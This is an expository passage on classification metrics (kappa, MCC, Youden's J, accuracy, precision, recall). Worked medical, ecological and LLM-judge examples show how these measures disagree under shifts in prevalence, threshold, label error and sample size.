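Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, describe another use for kappa, in epidemiology. When researchers misclassify people on a characteristic such as exposure to a chemical, its observed association with a disease is usually weakened. Under certain conditions, kappa between two measurements of the characteristic indicates how much the errors weaken the odds ratio. Thompson and Walter warn that the errors in the two measurements may not be independent. For example, two doctors who misread the same scans in the same way can have a high kappa even though both are wrong.

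Replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured. Vach and Gerke, in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that the two compare observed agreement with conceptually different standards and respond to prevalence in completely different ways. AC1 may stay high for the two doctors when the disease is rare, but that doesn't mean one examination predicts the next any better.

Kappa is still not a good measure of how well a classifier separates two known classes, because it treats both sets of labels alike. That makes sense for two doctors, who can each be wrong, but a classifier's labels are compared with classes that are correct by definition. Powers recommends MCC for comparing two equally valid sets of labels and J for judging a classifier against the truth.

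## Worked tables in which the measures disagree

Powers shows that all four of the usual measures can rise while J falls, using two tables of 100 cases each:

| | TP / FN / FP / TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 30 / 30 / 12 / 28 | 0.580 | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.186 | 0.2000 |
| Classifier 2 | 56 / 12 / 20 / 12 | 0.680 | 0.737 | 0.824 | 0.213 | 0.1985 |

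Between the two tables, prevalence rises from 0.60 to 0.68 and bias from 0.42 to 0.76. F1, Markedness and MCC rise along with accuracy, precision, recall and kappa, so Informedness is the only measure in Powers's comparison that falls.

But J falls by only 0.0015. If classifier 2 had correctly classified one more of the 32 negative cases, its J would have been 0.230 and the ranking would have reversed. In tables this small, the standard error of the difference between the two J values is about 0.14. A test for comparing J in two independent groups, such as the one in *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, would show no significant difference between these classifiers.

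It isn't clear that the predictions in either table beat guessing. Powers gives six chi-squared statistics for each table, half of which use only the positive labels or the positive class, and none shows a significant difference from chance. Fisher's exact test does show one, but Powers considers it inappropriate because it assumes that the experimenter fixed prevalence and bias in advance. The usual chi-squared statistic over all four cells, which equals the number of cases times MCC squared, is 3.94 for one table and 4.70 for the other, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The two tables therefore prove only that the disagreement is arithmetically possible.

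### A pair with a larger gap

It is easy to construct a pair in which J falls much further. Suppose one clinic tries test A on 1,000 people, half of whom are sick, and another tries test B on 1,000 people, 900 of whom are sick:

| | TP / FN / FP / TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 380 / 120 / 120 / 380 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Test B | 900 / 0 / 60 / 40 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

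Test B finds everyone who is sick, but it also flags 60% of healthy people, compared with 24% for test A. Someone who read only the first four scores would think test B better in every respect. They would not see the problem from MCC either, since it rises from 0.52 to 0.61.

Two things differ between these rows, the test and the population. TPR and FPR are enough to work out how each test would have scored in the other clinic:

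| | Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.760 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Test B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Test A | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.966 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Test B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.938 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Test A has the higher precision in both populations. Test B appeared more precise only because most of its patients were sick. Accuracy and kappa are higher for test A when half the people are sick but higher for test B when 90% are, so the ranking on these two measures depends on the population.

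If test A stays in its balanced population while test B is tried in populations with more and more sick people, the four measures become higher for test B at different points. Recall is higher from the start. Accuracy overtakes test A's at a prevalence of 0.60, precision at 0.66 and kappa at 0.81, so all four are higher for test B only when more than 81% of its population is sick.

### Judges that label the same responses

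Tests A and B never met the same patients. Collot and colleagues give two real comparisons in which both classifiers labelled the same cases. The classifiers are language models that judge other models' responses. Judges A and B looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Judges C and D worked on a different set of 1,000 responses, 200 of which were positive. The paper gives the counts but not kappa or MCC, which follow from them:

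| | TP / FN / FP / TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ | MCC | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 / 20 / 133 / 784 | 0.847 | 0.321 | 0.759 | 0.379 | 0.427 | 0.614 |
| Judge B | 47 / 36 / 69 / 848 | 0.895 | 0.405 | 0.566 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.491 |
| Judge C | 50 / 150 / 20 / 780 | 0.830 | 0.714 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.353 | 0.225 |
| Judge D | 40 / 160 / 0 / 800 | 0.840 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.408 | 0.200 |

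Judge B has higher accuracy, precision, kappa and F1 (0.47 versus 0.45) than judge A, but its J is 0.12 lower. Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because a judge with a higher J shows more of the true difference between two models.

Compared with judge A, judge B misses 16 more violations and raises 64 fewer false alarms. Someone who thinks a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose judge A, and someone who thinks it is less than four times as bad should choose judge B. Accuracy counts the two errors equally. J counts a miss as 917/83, or about 11, false alarms. The number four lies between these two weights, which is why the measures disagree. (It is the wedge condition from the discussion of accuracy, in whole responses rather than rates.)

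The gap in J is also based on only 83 violations, of which one judge caught 16 more than the other. The uncertainty in the gap depends on how often both judges missed the same violations, which the counts do not show.

Judges C and D show another pattern. Judge D flags only 40 responses, all of them correctly, and has higher accuracy and precision than judge C but lower kappa and J. Its kappa is lower because it labels only 10 more responses correctly than judge C, while a guesser who flags 40 responses instead of 70 can expect 18 more correct labels by chance.

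Replacing kappa with MCC removes one disagreement with J but creates another. Like J, MCC is higher for judge A than for judge B, though only marginally, whereas kappa is higher for B. MCC is clearly higher for judge D than for judge C, whereas J and kappa are both higher for C.

### One classifier in four populations

The measures can also disagree about a classifier that hasn't changed at all. Baygin and colleagues take the screening test's rates, a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, and apply them to 10,000 people at several prevalences:

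| Prevalence | TP / FN / FP / TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 / 1,000 / 500 / 4,500 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.80 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 800 / 200 / 900 / 8,100 | 0.890 | 0.471 | 0.80 | 0.534 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 80 / 20 / 990 / 8,910 | 0.899 | 0.075 | 0.80 | 0.121 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 8 / 2 / 999 / 8,991 | 0.900 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.70 |

The top and bottom rows describe the same test. Suppose two research groups published them as results for two different tests. Readers who go by accuracy would prefer the test in the bottom row, while those who go by precision or kappa would think it almost worthless.

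Recall and J stay constant because the example fixes both rates. In a real sample with only ten sick people, one more miss would lower each by 0.10.

Kappa can also fall as prevalence rises. For these rates, it is highest, at 0.706, when about 41% of people are sick, and falls to 0.40 when 90% are. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise finds that kappa and MCC are lower at very low and very high prevalence, while F1 keeps rising with prevalence.

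### When both error rates improve and the score falls

In every disagreement so far between two different classifiers, one was better on the positives and the other on the negatives, so a defender of accuracy or kappa can reply that J merely weighs the two kinds of error differently. That reply doesn't apply to an example in *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024), an article about models that predict a compound's biological activity from its chemical structure.

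Chemists often restrict such a model to its applicability domain, the range of compounds for which they consider its predictions meaningful. In the example, which uses synthetic data, this means discarding 1,000 of 2,000 compounds. Among those that remain, the model does better on active and inactive compounds alike:

| | All compounds | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| TP / FN / FP / TN | 816 / 384 / 120 / 680 | 639 / 261 / 11 / 89 |
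| Prevalence | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| TPR | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| Precision | 0.872 | 0.983 |
| κ | 0.502 | 0.284 |
| MCC | 0.520 | 0.377 |
| J | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After the restriction, the model misses a smaller share of the positives and raises false alarms on a smaller share of the negatives, so it has improved however the two errors are weighted. Accuracy still falls because nine tenths of the compounds are now active, and the model is weaker on those. Kappa also falls, by almost half.

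Guesné and colleagues recommend recalculating each measure as if half the cases were positive. MCC then rises from 0.538 to 0.610, in line with the two rates. At that prevalence, kappa equals J and accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so using either one amounts to using J. Recalculating at a shared prevalence other than one half may not remove the disagreement. At 0.90, accuracy and kappa still rank tests A and B in the opposite order from J.

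### Precision and recall on one data set

Precision and recall don't both move in the opposite direction to J in either pair of judges. They can't do so on a single data set if the starting classifier is better than chance.

To prove it, write both measures in terms of bias and J. The formula for recall is

recall = β + (1 − π)·J.

The formula for precision was π + (1 − β)·M, and since π(1 − π)·J = β(1 − β)·M, it can also be written as

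precision = π + π(1 − π)·J/β.

Now keep π fixed, start from a classifier with a positive J, and compare it with one whose J is lower.

1. If precision is higher for the new classifier, J/β must be higher. Since J is lower, β must be lower too, and by a larger proportion.
2. If recall is higher for the new classifier, β must be higher, because the other term, (1 − π)·J, is lower.
3. Bias cannot be both lower and higher, so precision and recall cannot both be higher.

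A classifier that separates the classes less well can have higher precision only if it labels fewer cases positive, and higher recall only if it labels more cases positive.

If the screening test found 90 of the 100 sick people instead of 80, it could raise at most 101 false alarms, up from 90, and still have higher precision than before. Its J would then be at least 0.788, compared with 0.70. Accuracy could still fall. With exactly 101 false alarms, the test would label 889 people correctly, one fewer than before, even though its precision, recall, kappa and J would all be higher.

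The condition that the first classifier beats chance is necessary. Among 100 sick and 100 healthy people, a test that flags 10 of the sick and 30 of the healthy has a J of −0.20. A second test that flags 50 of the sick and 90 of the healthy has higher precision (0.357 versus 0.25) and higher recall (0.50 versus 0.10), but a lower J (−0.40).

*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* proves that on a given data set, each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision-recall curve made from the same two-by-two tables, as long as recall is not zero. At equal recall and prevalence, higher precision means a lower FPR, so if one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's throughout, its precision-recall curve does too.

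On one data set, at most three of the four measures can move in the opposite direction to J. Accuracy, precision and kappa do so from judge A to judge B. Accuracy, recall and kappa do so from test A to test B in the population where 90% are sick. All four can do so only if prevalence differs between the tables.

The table with the lower J must also have the higher prevalence. The odds that a flagged person is sick are the prevalence odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. If recall rises while J falls, J becomes a smaller share of TPR and FPR a larger one, so TPR/FPR falls. Precision can then rise only if the prevalence odds rise by a larger factor than TPR/FPR falls. From test A to test B, TPR/FPR falls from 3.17 to 1.67, but the prevalence odds rise from 1 to 9.

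The same is true of Powers's pair. At classifier 1's prevalence of 0.60, classifier 2's precision would have been 0.664 instead of 0.737, which is below classifier 1's 0.714. Its accuracy, recall and kappa would still have been higher than classifier 1's.

### Which measures can move against J, and how often they do

By the earlier formulas for accuracy and kappa, at a given prevalence and J both measures gain from a lower bias when positives are the minority, and from a higher one when positives are the majority. The table gives the answer for each case, starting from a better-than-chance classifier:

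| Can the measure rise while J falls? | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prevalence, same bias | No | No | No | No |
| Same prevalence, fewer cases labelled positive | Only if positives are the minority | Yes | No | Only if positives are the minority |
| Same prevalence, more cases labelled positive | Only if positives are the majority | No | Yes | Only if positives are the majority |
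| Different prevalence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If two classifiers label the same number of cases positive on the same data, all five measures rank them identically. Comparing classifiers at the same bias is therefore one way to avoid these disagreements on one data set.

When only prevalence changes, J and recall stay the same, while the other three measures can move.

*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) examines how often measures disagree, starting with every possible combination of one true labelling and two predicted ones on tiny data sets. With two cases, all the paper's measures agree. With four, accuracy and F1 differ from the rest, but balanced accuracy, kappa and MCC still agree with one another.

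They then counted disagreements between measures in a working weather service, whose model predicts whether it will rain at a given place over periods from ten minutes to two hours ahead. They applied six thresholds to the model's probabilities and logged the results for 12 days. Balanced accuracy, which ranks classifiers exactly as J does, disagreed with accuracy in 96.5% of comparisons, with kappa in 58.9%, with F1 in 55.6% and with MCC in 52.0%. Kappa and F1 disagreed with each other in only 3.3%.

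Gösgens and colleagues explain the first figure by noting that accuracy tended to be higher at high thresholds and balanced accuracy at low ones, so choosing by one measure almost always gave a different threshold from choosing by the other. The figure depends on which thresholds they compared. For the scoring classifier of Baygin and colleagues, accuracy and J disagree on six of the ten pairs of thresholds.

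The measures seem to agree more closely in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, which calculates them for 4,851 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, all at chance level or better. The rank correlations among J, kappa, MCC and the diagnostic odds ratio range from 0.93 to 0.98, and those between accuracy and these measures range from 0.81 to 0.86. When prevalence is 0.5, accuracy necessarily correlates almost perfectly with J.

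These correlations come from a grid that runs from useless classifiers to perfect ones. If two points are picked from it, one is often better on both classes, and any sensible measure will then rank them the same way if prevalence is equal. Tuning a threshold is different because any move along a ROC curve that changes both the true and false positive rates raises or lowers them together. Such a move always trades misses against false alarms, so the measures can disagree about whether it is an improvement.

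## Whether Informedness stays fixed when prevalence and bias move

The formula J = TPR − FPR guarantees a constant J only when the class mix changes while TPR and FPR stay fixed, as Baygin and colleagues note, not under other kinds of shift. People who call J independent of prevalence and bias usually have two correct facts in mind: prevalence does not appear in the formula, and a guesser has an expected J of zero at any bias.

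A published J is reliable for a new population only if TPR and FPR are the same there and the classifier keeps its threshold or moves to one that is just as good. The reference labels must also be correct, and the test set must have contained enough cases of both classes.

### When the patients change along with prevalence

*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", but notes that study design and population can make them vary with prevalence. An invented example shows how that happens.

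Suppose half of the sick people in the screening example are severe cases and half are mild, and a quarter of the healthy people are borderline. The test flags 95% of severe cases, 65% of mild cases, 25% of borderline people and 5% of the clearly healthy. Its TPR is 0.80 and its FPR 0.10, as before. Now suppose we give the same test to the general public, where most cases are mild, and to patients at a specialist clinic, where most cases are severe and most healthy patients have symptoms too.

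| | Prevalence | Severe, among the sick | Borderline, among the healthy | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.02 | 20% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Original population | 0.10 | 50% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Specialist clinic | 0.50 | 80% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Each kind of person has the same chance of testing positive in every row, but FPR triples from the top row to the bottom row. J changes less because TPR and FPR rise together. If the sick people were mostly mild cases, as in the general public, but the mix of healthy people stayed as it was originally, J would be 0.61.

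Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* varies prevalence by shifting the average of an underlying trait while keeping the threshold fixed. Sensitivity and specificity then vary by 30%, and the likelihood ratios, such as TPR/FPR, change tenfold. Brenner and Gefeller had already studied a hypothetical trait of this kind in 1997 and found that sensitivity could depend on prevalence about as strongly as precision does.

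In 6,909 diagnostic studies from Cochrane reviews, which pool medical evidence, sensitivity also tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times those in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times. Applied to the screening test's rates, those ratios would raise TPR from 0.80 to 0.85 and FPR from 0.10 to 0.19, so J would fall from 0.70 to 0.66.

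An earlier analysis of 416 studies in 23 meta-analyses found the same fall in specificity but no consistent change in sensitivity. If only specificity changed, the same odds ratio would lower the screening test's J to 0.61. Within single meta-analyses, the difference in sensitivity or specificity between the lowest and highest prevalence ranged from nothing to 40 percentage points. One of the larger differences was for spiral CT scans, which doctors use to look for blood clots in the lungs:

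| Prevalence of clots | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 82% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

J falls by 0.10, while specificity falls by 0.39 and sensitivity rises by 0.29. J therefore changes less than either rate here, but it doesn't reflect the large change in how the scan performs. The scan misses 31% of clots at the lower prevalence and only 2% at the higher one.

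The rates can change along with prevalence without prevalence itself being the cause. The things that make a disease more common in a group of patients, such as referral by another doctor, often also change which sick and healthy people are in the group.

*Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons prevalence can differ. Someone may have selected cases by their labels, or the inputs may differ, for instance because one group of patients is older. Selecting at random within each class preserves TPR and FPR, while a change in the inputs generally does not.

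Their example is 679 lung nodules, 357 of them malignant. A simple neural network classifies about 75% correctly, with similar error rates for the two classes, so its J is about 0.50. If researchers had picked the nodules at random within each class, J would be the same in a screening programme where one nodule in a hundred is malignant. But Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that clinicians who assemble a balanced data set by hand may discard ambiguous cases. In the original screening population, leaving out the borderline healthy people would lower FPR from 0.10 to 0.05 and raise J to 0.75.

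### The true skill statistic in ecology

Ecologists have argued about the same question since 2006, when Allouche, Tsoar and Kadmon recommended J for judging maps of where a species lives. A species distribution model uses conditions such as climate to predict whether a species is present at each site. Ecologists call J the true skill statistic, and many adopted it because kappa depends on how common the species is.

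Allouche and colleagues used a simulation to support the claim that J is independent of prevalence. Somodi, Lepesi and Botta‐Dukát (2017), in *Prevalence dependence in model goodness measures with special emphasis on true skill*, point out that the simulation's design guaranteed this result. It fixed TPR and specificity at 0.8 each, or at 0.7 and 0.9, so J was 0.6 whatever the prevalence. The small variations in the published graph came from rounding the cells to whole numbers. Somodi and colleagues agree that J is independent of prevalence when the error rates are fixed. They object to treating the simulation as evidence that the rates of real models stay fixed, especially since J did vary with prevalence in Allouche and colleagues' field data.

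Leroy, Delsol and colleagues (2018), in *Without quality presence–absence data, discrimination metrics such as TSS can be misleading*, go further and say that J depends on prevalence even under ideal conditions. They compare three models that they describe as performing identically. The FPR column follows from their figures:

| Prevalence | Recall | Precision | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.60 |
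| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.70 |

These models perform identically only if equal recall and precision mean equal performance. To keep its precision at 0.70 for a rarer species, a model must wrongly mark a much smaller share of the empty sites as occupied, so FPR falls and J rises. Allouche and colleagues found J constant when they held TPR and FPR fixed, and Leroy and colleagues found F1 constant when they held recall and precision fixed. Both results were inevitable because each measure is calculated from the quantities held fixed.

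Their simulations include a case that counts against their definition. One model finds every site where the species lives, but 40% of the sites it marks are empty. At a prevalence of 0.01, it leaves 99.3% of the empty sites unmarked. At a prevalence of 0.60, the highest they use, these rates require it to mark every site. F1 is 0.75 in both cases, while J falls from 0.99 to 0. J gives the better description, because a map with every site marked doesn't separate occupied sites from empty ones.

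Leroy and colleagues make a stronger point about the size of the map. Suppose a model has the screening test's rates on 1,000 forest sites, 100 of which the species occupies. Someone then adds 9,000 desert sites to the map, and the model correctly predicts that the species is absent from all of them. The 90 false alarms are spread over 9,900 empty sites instead of 900, so FPR falls from 0.10 to 0.009 and J rises from 0.70 to 0.79. The model predicts the forest no better than before. Prevalence also fell, from 0.10 to 0.01, but J rose because the desert sites were easy to classify.

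A comparison of two species on one map can go wrong in the same way. If one species lives only on mountain tops, most of the map is as easy for its model to classify as the desert was.

### Moving the threshold

Moving the threshold alone can change J. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, provides a standard model. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed in each class, with a mean of −1 for healthy people, a mean of 1 for sick people, and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The distance between the means, called d′, is 2, and it measures how well the scores separate the classes.

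| Threshold | TPR | FPR | J | Area under the ROC curve | Odds ratio skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.309 | 0.006 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The scores are the same in every row. J falls by more than half, while the area under the curve stays the same because it covers all thresholds. A weaker classifier, with d′ of 1 and an area of 0.76, has a J of 0.38 at its best threshold. Comparing J values would wrongly suggest that it separates the classes better than the classifier in the bottom row.

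Small threshold moves affect J much less, because J is highest midway between the two averages and changes slowly near there. Moving the threshold from that midpoint to 0.5 lowers J only to 0.62, although with equal classes it reduces the share of people flagged from 50% to 38%.

Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, draws the ROC curve along which each measure is constant. For J, it is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. A classifier moves along such a line as its threshold changes if, for example, healthy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and sick scores evenly between 0.70 and 1.70. A threshold of 0.90 then flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, as the screening test does. Any threshold from 0.70 to 1 gives the same J, because raising it within that range reduces the flagged share of each class by the same amount.

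In this example, scores above 1 come only from sick people and scores below 0.70 only from healthy people. A score between these limits doesn't help distinguish sick people from healthy ones. This is a version of the know-or-guess model. Accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation also imply threshold models, and Swets gives them and J the near-failing grade of D.

The evidence is in a companion article, *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986), which collects ROC curves from experiments on vision, memory and animal learning, and from practical fields such as weather forecasting, lie detection and medical imaging. On axes scaled so that normal distributions produce straight lines, the curves are close to straight, with slopes mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, whereas threshold models predict bent lines. In one experiment, four observers rated how sure they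 were that they had seen a faint spot of light, and the slopes of their curves ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

Swets compared the observed curves with the threshold models mostly by eye and chose psychological data with little noise, so this is not a test on a random sample of classifiers. But the conclusion does not depend on the scores being exactly normal, because J is constant only along a straight stretch of the ROC curve with a slope of 1, and a smoothly curved ROC has no such stretch.

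Swets prefers the area under an ROC curve fitted on those axes, with a slope that can vary. He gives a C to the log odds ratio and to Yule's Q, which is the same as the odds ratio skill score. In the table, that score rises slightly as the threshold becomes stricter, but it is much steadier than J, despite the flaw that led Ebert and Milne to reject it.

A defender of J can reply that a deployed classifier has one threshold and that its users have to act on the labels it gives there. If a clinic uses the threshold of 1.5, its test misses 69% of the sick, and those patients aren't helped by a different threshold that would have found them. The J of 0.30 and the area of 0.92 are both correct, because J describes the labels and the area describes the scores.

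That reply works for judging a finished classifier, but not for deciding how to improve one or explaining why J has fallen, because J alone doesn't show whether the problem is the threshold or the scores. If the area under the curve has stayed the same while J has dropped, the first thing to try is a different threshold. If both have dropped, the scores have become less informative.

### When the reference labels contain errors

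The analysis so far assumes that the reference labels are correct. In practice they come from a biopsy report, a second test or a human annotator, any of which can be wrong. Label errors make the measured J depend on prevalence even if the classifier's real TPR and FPR are constant.

Suppose the classifier's errors are independent of errors in the reference labels, both among people who are really sick and among those who are healthy. Let *a* be the share of people with a positive reference label who are really sick, and *b* the share of people with a negative reference label who are really sick.

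1. Among people with a positive reference label, the classifier flags a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR, which equals FPR + a·J.
2. Among people with a negative reference label, it flags FPR + b·J.
3. The measured J is the first of these minus the second, which is (a − b)·J.

The difference a − b is the Markedness of the reference labels, so

measured J = true J × Markedness of the reference labels.

Markedness depends on prevalence. The table shows the result when the reference labels are 95% sensitive and 95% specific, both for a perfect classifier and for the screening test with its true J of 0.70:

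| True prevalence | Positive reference labels that are correct | Measured J, perfect classifier | Measured J, screening test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | 0.679 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

When one person in twenty is sick, half of the people with positive reference labels are healthy. A perfect classifier labels them negative, but each one appears in the table as a miss.

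On one set of cases, errors of this kind multiply every classifier's J by the same number, so the ranking stays the same as long as the independence assumption holds for all of them. The ranking may change if the classifiers are tested on different sets. The screening test would have a much lower measured J on a population with 1% sick than on one with 50% sick, although J is supposed to avoid this dependence on prevalence. If the sensitivity and specificity of the reference are known, one can calculate its Markedness and divide the measured J by it, but at low prevalence this also magnifies any random error in the measured J.

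Label errors may also explain part of the pattern in the medical studies. In this example, the screening test's true rates stay fixed as prevalence rises from 0.05 to 0.50, but its measured TPR (sensitivity) rises from 0.45 to 0.77. Its measured FPR also rises, from 0.10 to 0.14, so its measured specificity falls.

If the classifier and the reference make the same mistakes, the measured J can be too high instead. A classifier that reproduced the 95% labels would have a measured J of 1, although its true J would be 0.90. At a prevalence of 0.05, the perfect classifier scores 0.50 on the same labels, so a model that has learned its annotators' mistakes can get a higher measured J than the perfect classifier.

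Ecologists have to deal with errors that go mainly in one direction. Somodi and colleagues consider a perfect model of where a species can live and vary the errors in the field records. In one of their cases, the survey overlooks a fixed share *e* of the occupied sites. With π as the recorded prevalence, J is

(1 − e − π) / ((1 − π)(1 − e)),

which is again the Markedness of the records. In another case, the species turns up at a fixed share *e* of unsuitable sites, perhaps because animals stray there from better ones. J is then (π − e) / (π(1 − e)). (The paper prints 1 + e in the denominator, but its own table gives 1 − e.) The two kinds of error have opposite effects:

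| Suitable share of sites | J if the survey overlooks 20% of presences | J if the species appears at 5% of unsuitable sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.99 |

Although the model is perfect in all six cells, overlooked presences make it look bad for common species, and stray animals make it look bad for rare ones. Somodi and colleagues offer no correction, but they expect less trouble when ecologists compare similar species, such as several kinds of tree, than when they compare butterflies with plants.

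Many ecological data sets, such as museum collections, have no records of absence, so researchers draw random sites from the map and treat them as absences. Leroy and colleagues warn that the species lives at some of these "pseudoabsences". If the sites are a random sample of the whole map, the model marks a share β of them, so the measured J is TPR − β. By the formula for recall, that equals (1 − π)·J. A perfect model scores 0.50 for a species that occupies half the map and 0.90 for one that occupies a tenth. Equally good models therefore score higher for rarer species, even if the recorded presences contain no errors.

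### How many positives the estimate rests on

Even with stable rates, a fixed threshold and correct labels, a test set gives only an estimate of J. TPR comes from the positives and FPR from the negatives, so with independent cases their sampling errors are independent and the variances add:

standard error of J = √[TPR(1 − TPR)/P + FPR(1 − FPR)/N],

where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. For 1,000 cases and the screening test's rates, this gives:

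| Prevalence | Positives | Standard error of J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 0.022 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.127 |

J has the same expected value in every row, but at a prevalence of 1% a rough 95% interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.45 to 0.95. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the ten positives, so testing more healthy people would hardly reduce it. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 at this prevalence would take about 40,000 people, about 400 of them sick. Deliberately collecting extra positives takes much less work and does not distort J as long as they are a random sample of the sick.

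The formula can also be badly wrong when an observed rate is 0 or 1. If a test raises no false alarms among 20 healthy people, its estimated FPR is zero, and the formula treats that estimate as exact. But a test with a true FPR of 10% would raise no false alarms in about one in eight such samples.

Related cases carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) address this in *Beyond Point Estimates* for test sets with several images or measurements from each patient. They write a measure as a smooth function of the four cell shares and estimate its variance from each patient's total contribution, not from individual images. In their simulations, methods that ignore the grouping understate the uncertainty. Their framework covers sensitivity and specificity, and therefore J.

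The difference can be large. Suppose the 1,000 cases are ten scans from each of 100 patients, ten of whom are sick. The simple formula gives a standard error of 0.041, as in the table. If all the scans from one patient get the same label, there are only 100 independent cases, and the standard error is 0.130.

Hong and colleagues also give a method for comparing two models on the same cases. It includes a covariance term for related errors, so it needs both models' labels for every case.

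Small samples add noise to J at a fixed threshold, but they don't raise or lower it on average. However, ecologists commonly try many thresholds and report the highest J. The highest of several noisy values tends to be too high, especially when either class is small. If someone tries every threshold on 100 cases with a useless model whose true J is zero, the expected maximum is about 0.12 with 50 positives and about 0.25 with 5.

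Somodi and colleagues measured this effect by simulation. They drew scores from four pairs of distributions, whose best possible J values are 0.75, 0.50, 0.29 and 0.04. They varied prevalence from 0.05 to 0.95, tried 19 thresholds on each data set and repeated every combination 1,000 times. With 100 cases, the average maximum J was highest for very rare and very common species and lower in between. Even for good models, prevalence alone changed it by almost 0.2. With 1,000 cases, only the weakest model still showed the effect, and with 10,000 cases it disappeared.

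Somodi and colleagues cite two ecological studies that preferred one model to another because of much smaller differences in maximum J, 0.06 in one study and 0.001 in the other. Choosing the threshold on separate data removes this upward bias, but with only five positives the resulting J estimate is still very uncertain.

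## Which measure suits which question

A person choosing a classifier usually has some idea of how much worse a missed positive is than a false alarm. If they also know the prevalence where the classifier will be used, they can rank classifiers by how much harm their errors would do, without any of the standard scores.

### Putting a price on errors

Take one false alarm as the unit of cost, and let a miss cost m units. The expected cost per case is

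cost = m·π·(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)·FPR.

J gives the two error rates equal weight, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as cost does only if a miss costs m = (1 − π)/π times as much as a false positive. This ratio is 9 at a prevalence of 10% and 99 at 1%.

Baygin and colleagues show how much the price matters. They chose five thresholds for their scoring classifier on 2,000 validation cases, each by a different rule, and then applied them to 2,000 test cases, 200 of them positive. They set m at 20. The table adds two other prices, with costs per 1,000 cases:

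| Rule for choosing the threshold | Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost, m = 1 | Cost, m = 9 | Cost, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 0.95 | 0.280 | 10 | 348 | 179 | 219 | 274 |
| Lowest cost at m = 20 | 0.353 | 16 | 239 | 127.5 | 191.5 | 279.5 |
| Highest J | 0.415 | 22 | 176 | 99 | 187 | 308 |
| Default | 0.500 | 36 | 108 | 72 | 216 | 414 |
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 44 | 67 | 55.5 | 231.5 | 473.5 |

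At m = 9, where J has the right weights, its threshold has the lowest cost of the five. This holds for any m between about 5 and 10.5, so J's weights need to be only roughly right here. Below that range, the threshold with the highest F1 has the lowest cost. Above it, the lowest-cost threshold is 0.353 up to an m of about 18 and 0.280 beyond that. The default of 0.50 never has the lowest cost. The rule that minimised cost on the validation cases narrowly missed the minimum on the test cases, because the two samples differ by chance.

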